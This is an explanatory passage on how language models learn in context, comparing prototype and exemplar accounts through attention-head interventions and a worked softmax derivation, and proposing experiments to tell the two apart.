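Interventions on attention heads suggest that models look up individual examples. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed it. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that switching off 1% of these heads substantially reduced few-shot accuracy in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, while switching off random heads had much less effect. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that both induction heads and function-vector heads contributed to few-shot accuracy in its three models, but removing function-vector heads reduced it more.

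*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a more complete mechanism for sorting sentences with arbitrary labels. In three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, heads in the upper layers match the new sentence's class against information stored with the earlier examples and copy the matching labels. Other heads suppress the most recent label, which would otherwise have too much influence. These heads are enough to reproduce the behaviour.

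Retrieval and averaging are less different than they sound. An attention head compares a query q from the new item with a key k_j from each example j, and its total attention to the examples of class c is proportional to

$$A_c = \sum_{j\in c} e^{\beta\, q\cdot k_j} \;\approx\; n_c\,\big(1+\beta\, q\cdot \bar k_c\big) \quad\text{for small } \beta$$

where β sets how selective the head is, n_c is the number of examples and k̄_c is their average key. An unselective head therefore compares the query with a class average, as a prototype learner does. Suppose the dot products are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for one class, and 0.5 three times for the other. With β = 1, the second class gets more attention (4.9 against 4.7) because its average is higher. With β = 5, the first gets more (93 against 37) because it contains the best match. The same circuit could thus follow either rule, depending on how strongly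 it weights similarity.

Accuracy alone rarely distinguishes learning by prototypes from learning by exemplars. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) sorted objects into categories using a language model's representations, and got 91% right with prototypes and 87% with exemplars. Behaviour over time can also mislead. In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) simulated learners that only memorise separate items, and some of these learners appeared to learn general classes first. That work concerns learning during training, but the same caution applies to learning from prompts.

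The claim that models learn prototypes in context therefore plausibly describes one family of tasks, but there is no direct evidence for the mechanism. The claim can be tested with classes that have the same average. If one class has examples at 0 and 10 on a line and the other has examples around 5, both averages are 5, so a prototype learner cannot separate them. A model that learned this task from a prompt would count against the claim, provided the positions describe the activations before the examples affect them. The claim also predicts that changing the examples without changing each class's average will leave the answers the same, and that an example closely resembling the test item will have no more influence than its share of the average allows.

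To test whether a model compares a new item with the average of each class or with individual examples, researchers could replace the model's stored information for every example with the average for its class. If accuracy fell sharply, the model must have been using individual examples. Causal tests have so far addressed other questions, such as which attention heads matter. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found by intervention that the model's predictions depend on a subspace for concepts in the middle to late layers. A model could use such a subspace for either kind of comparison.
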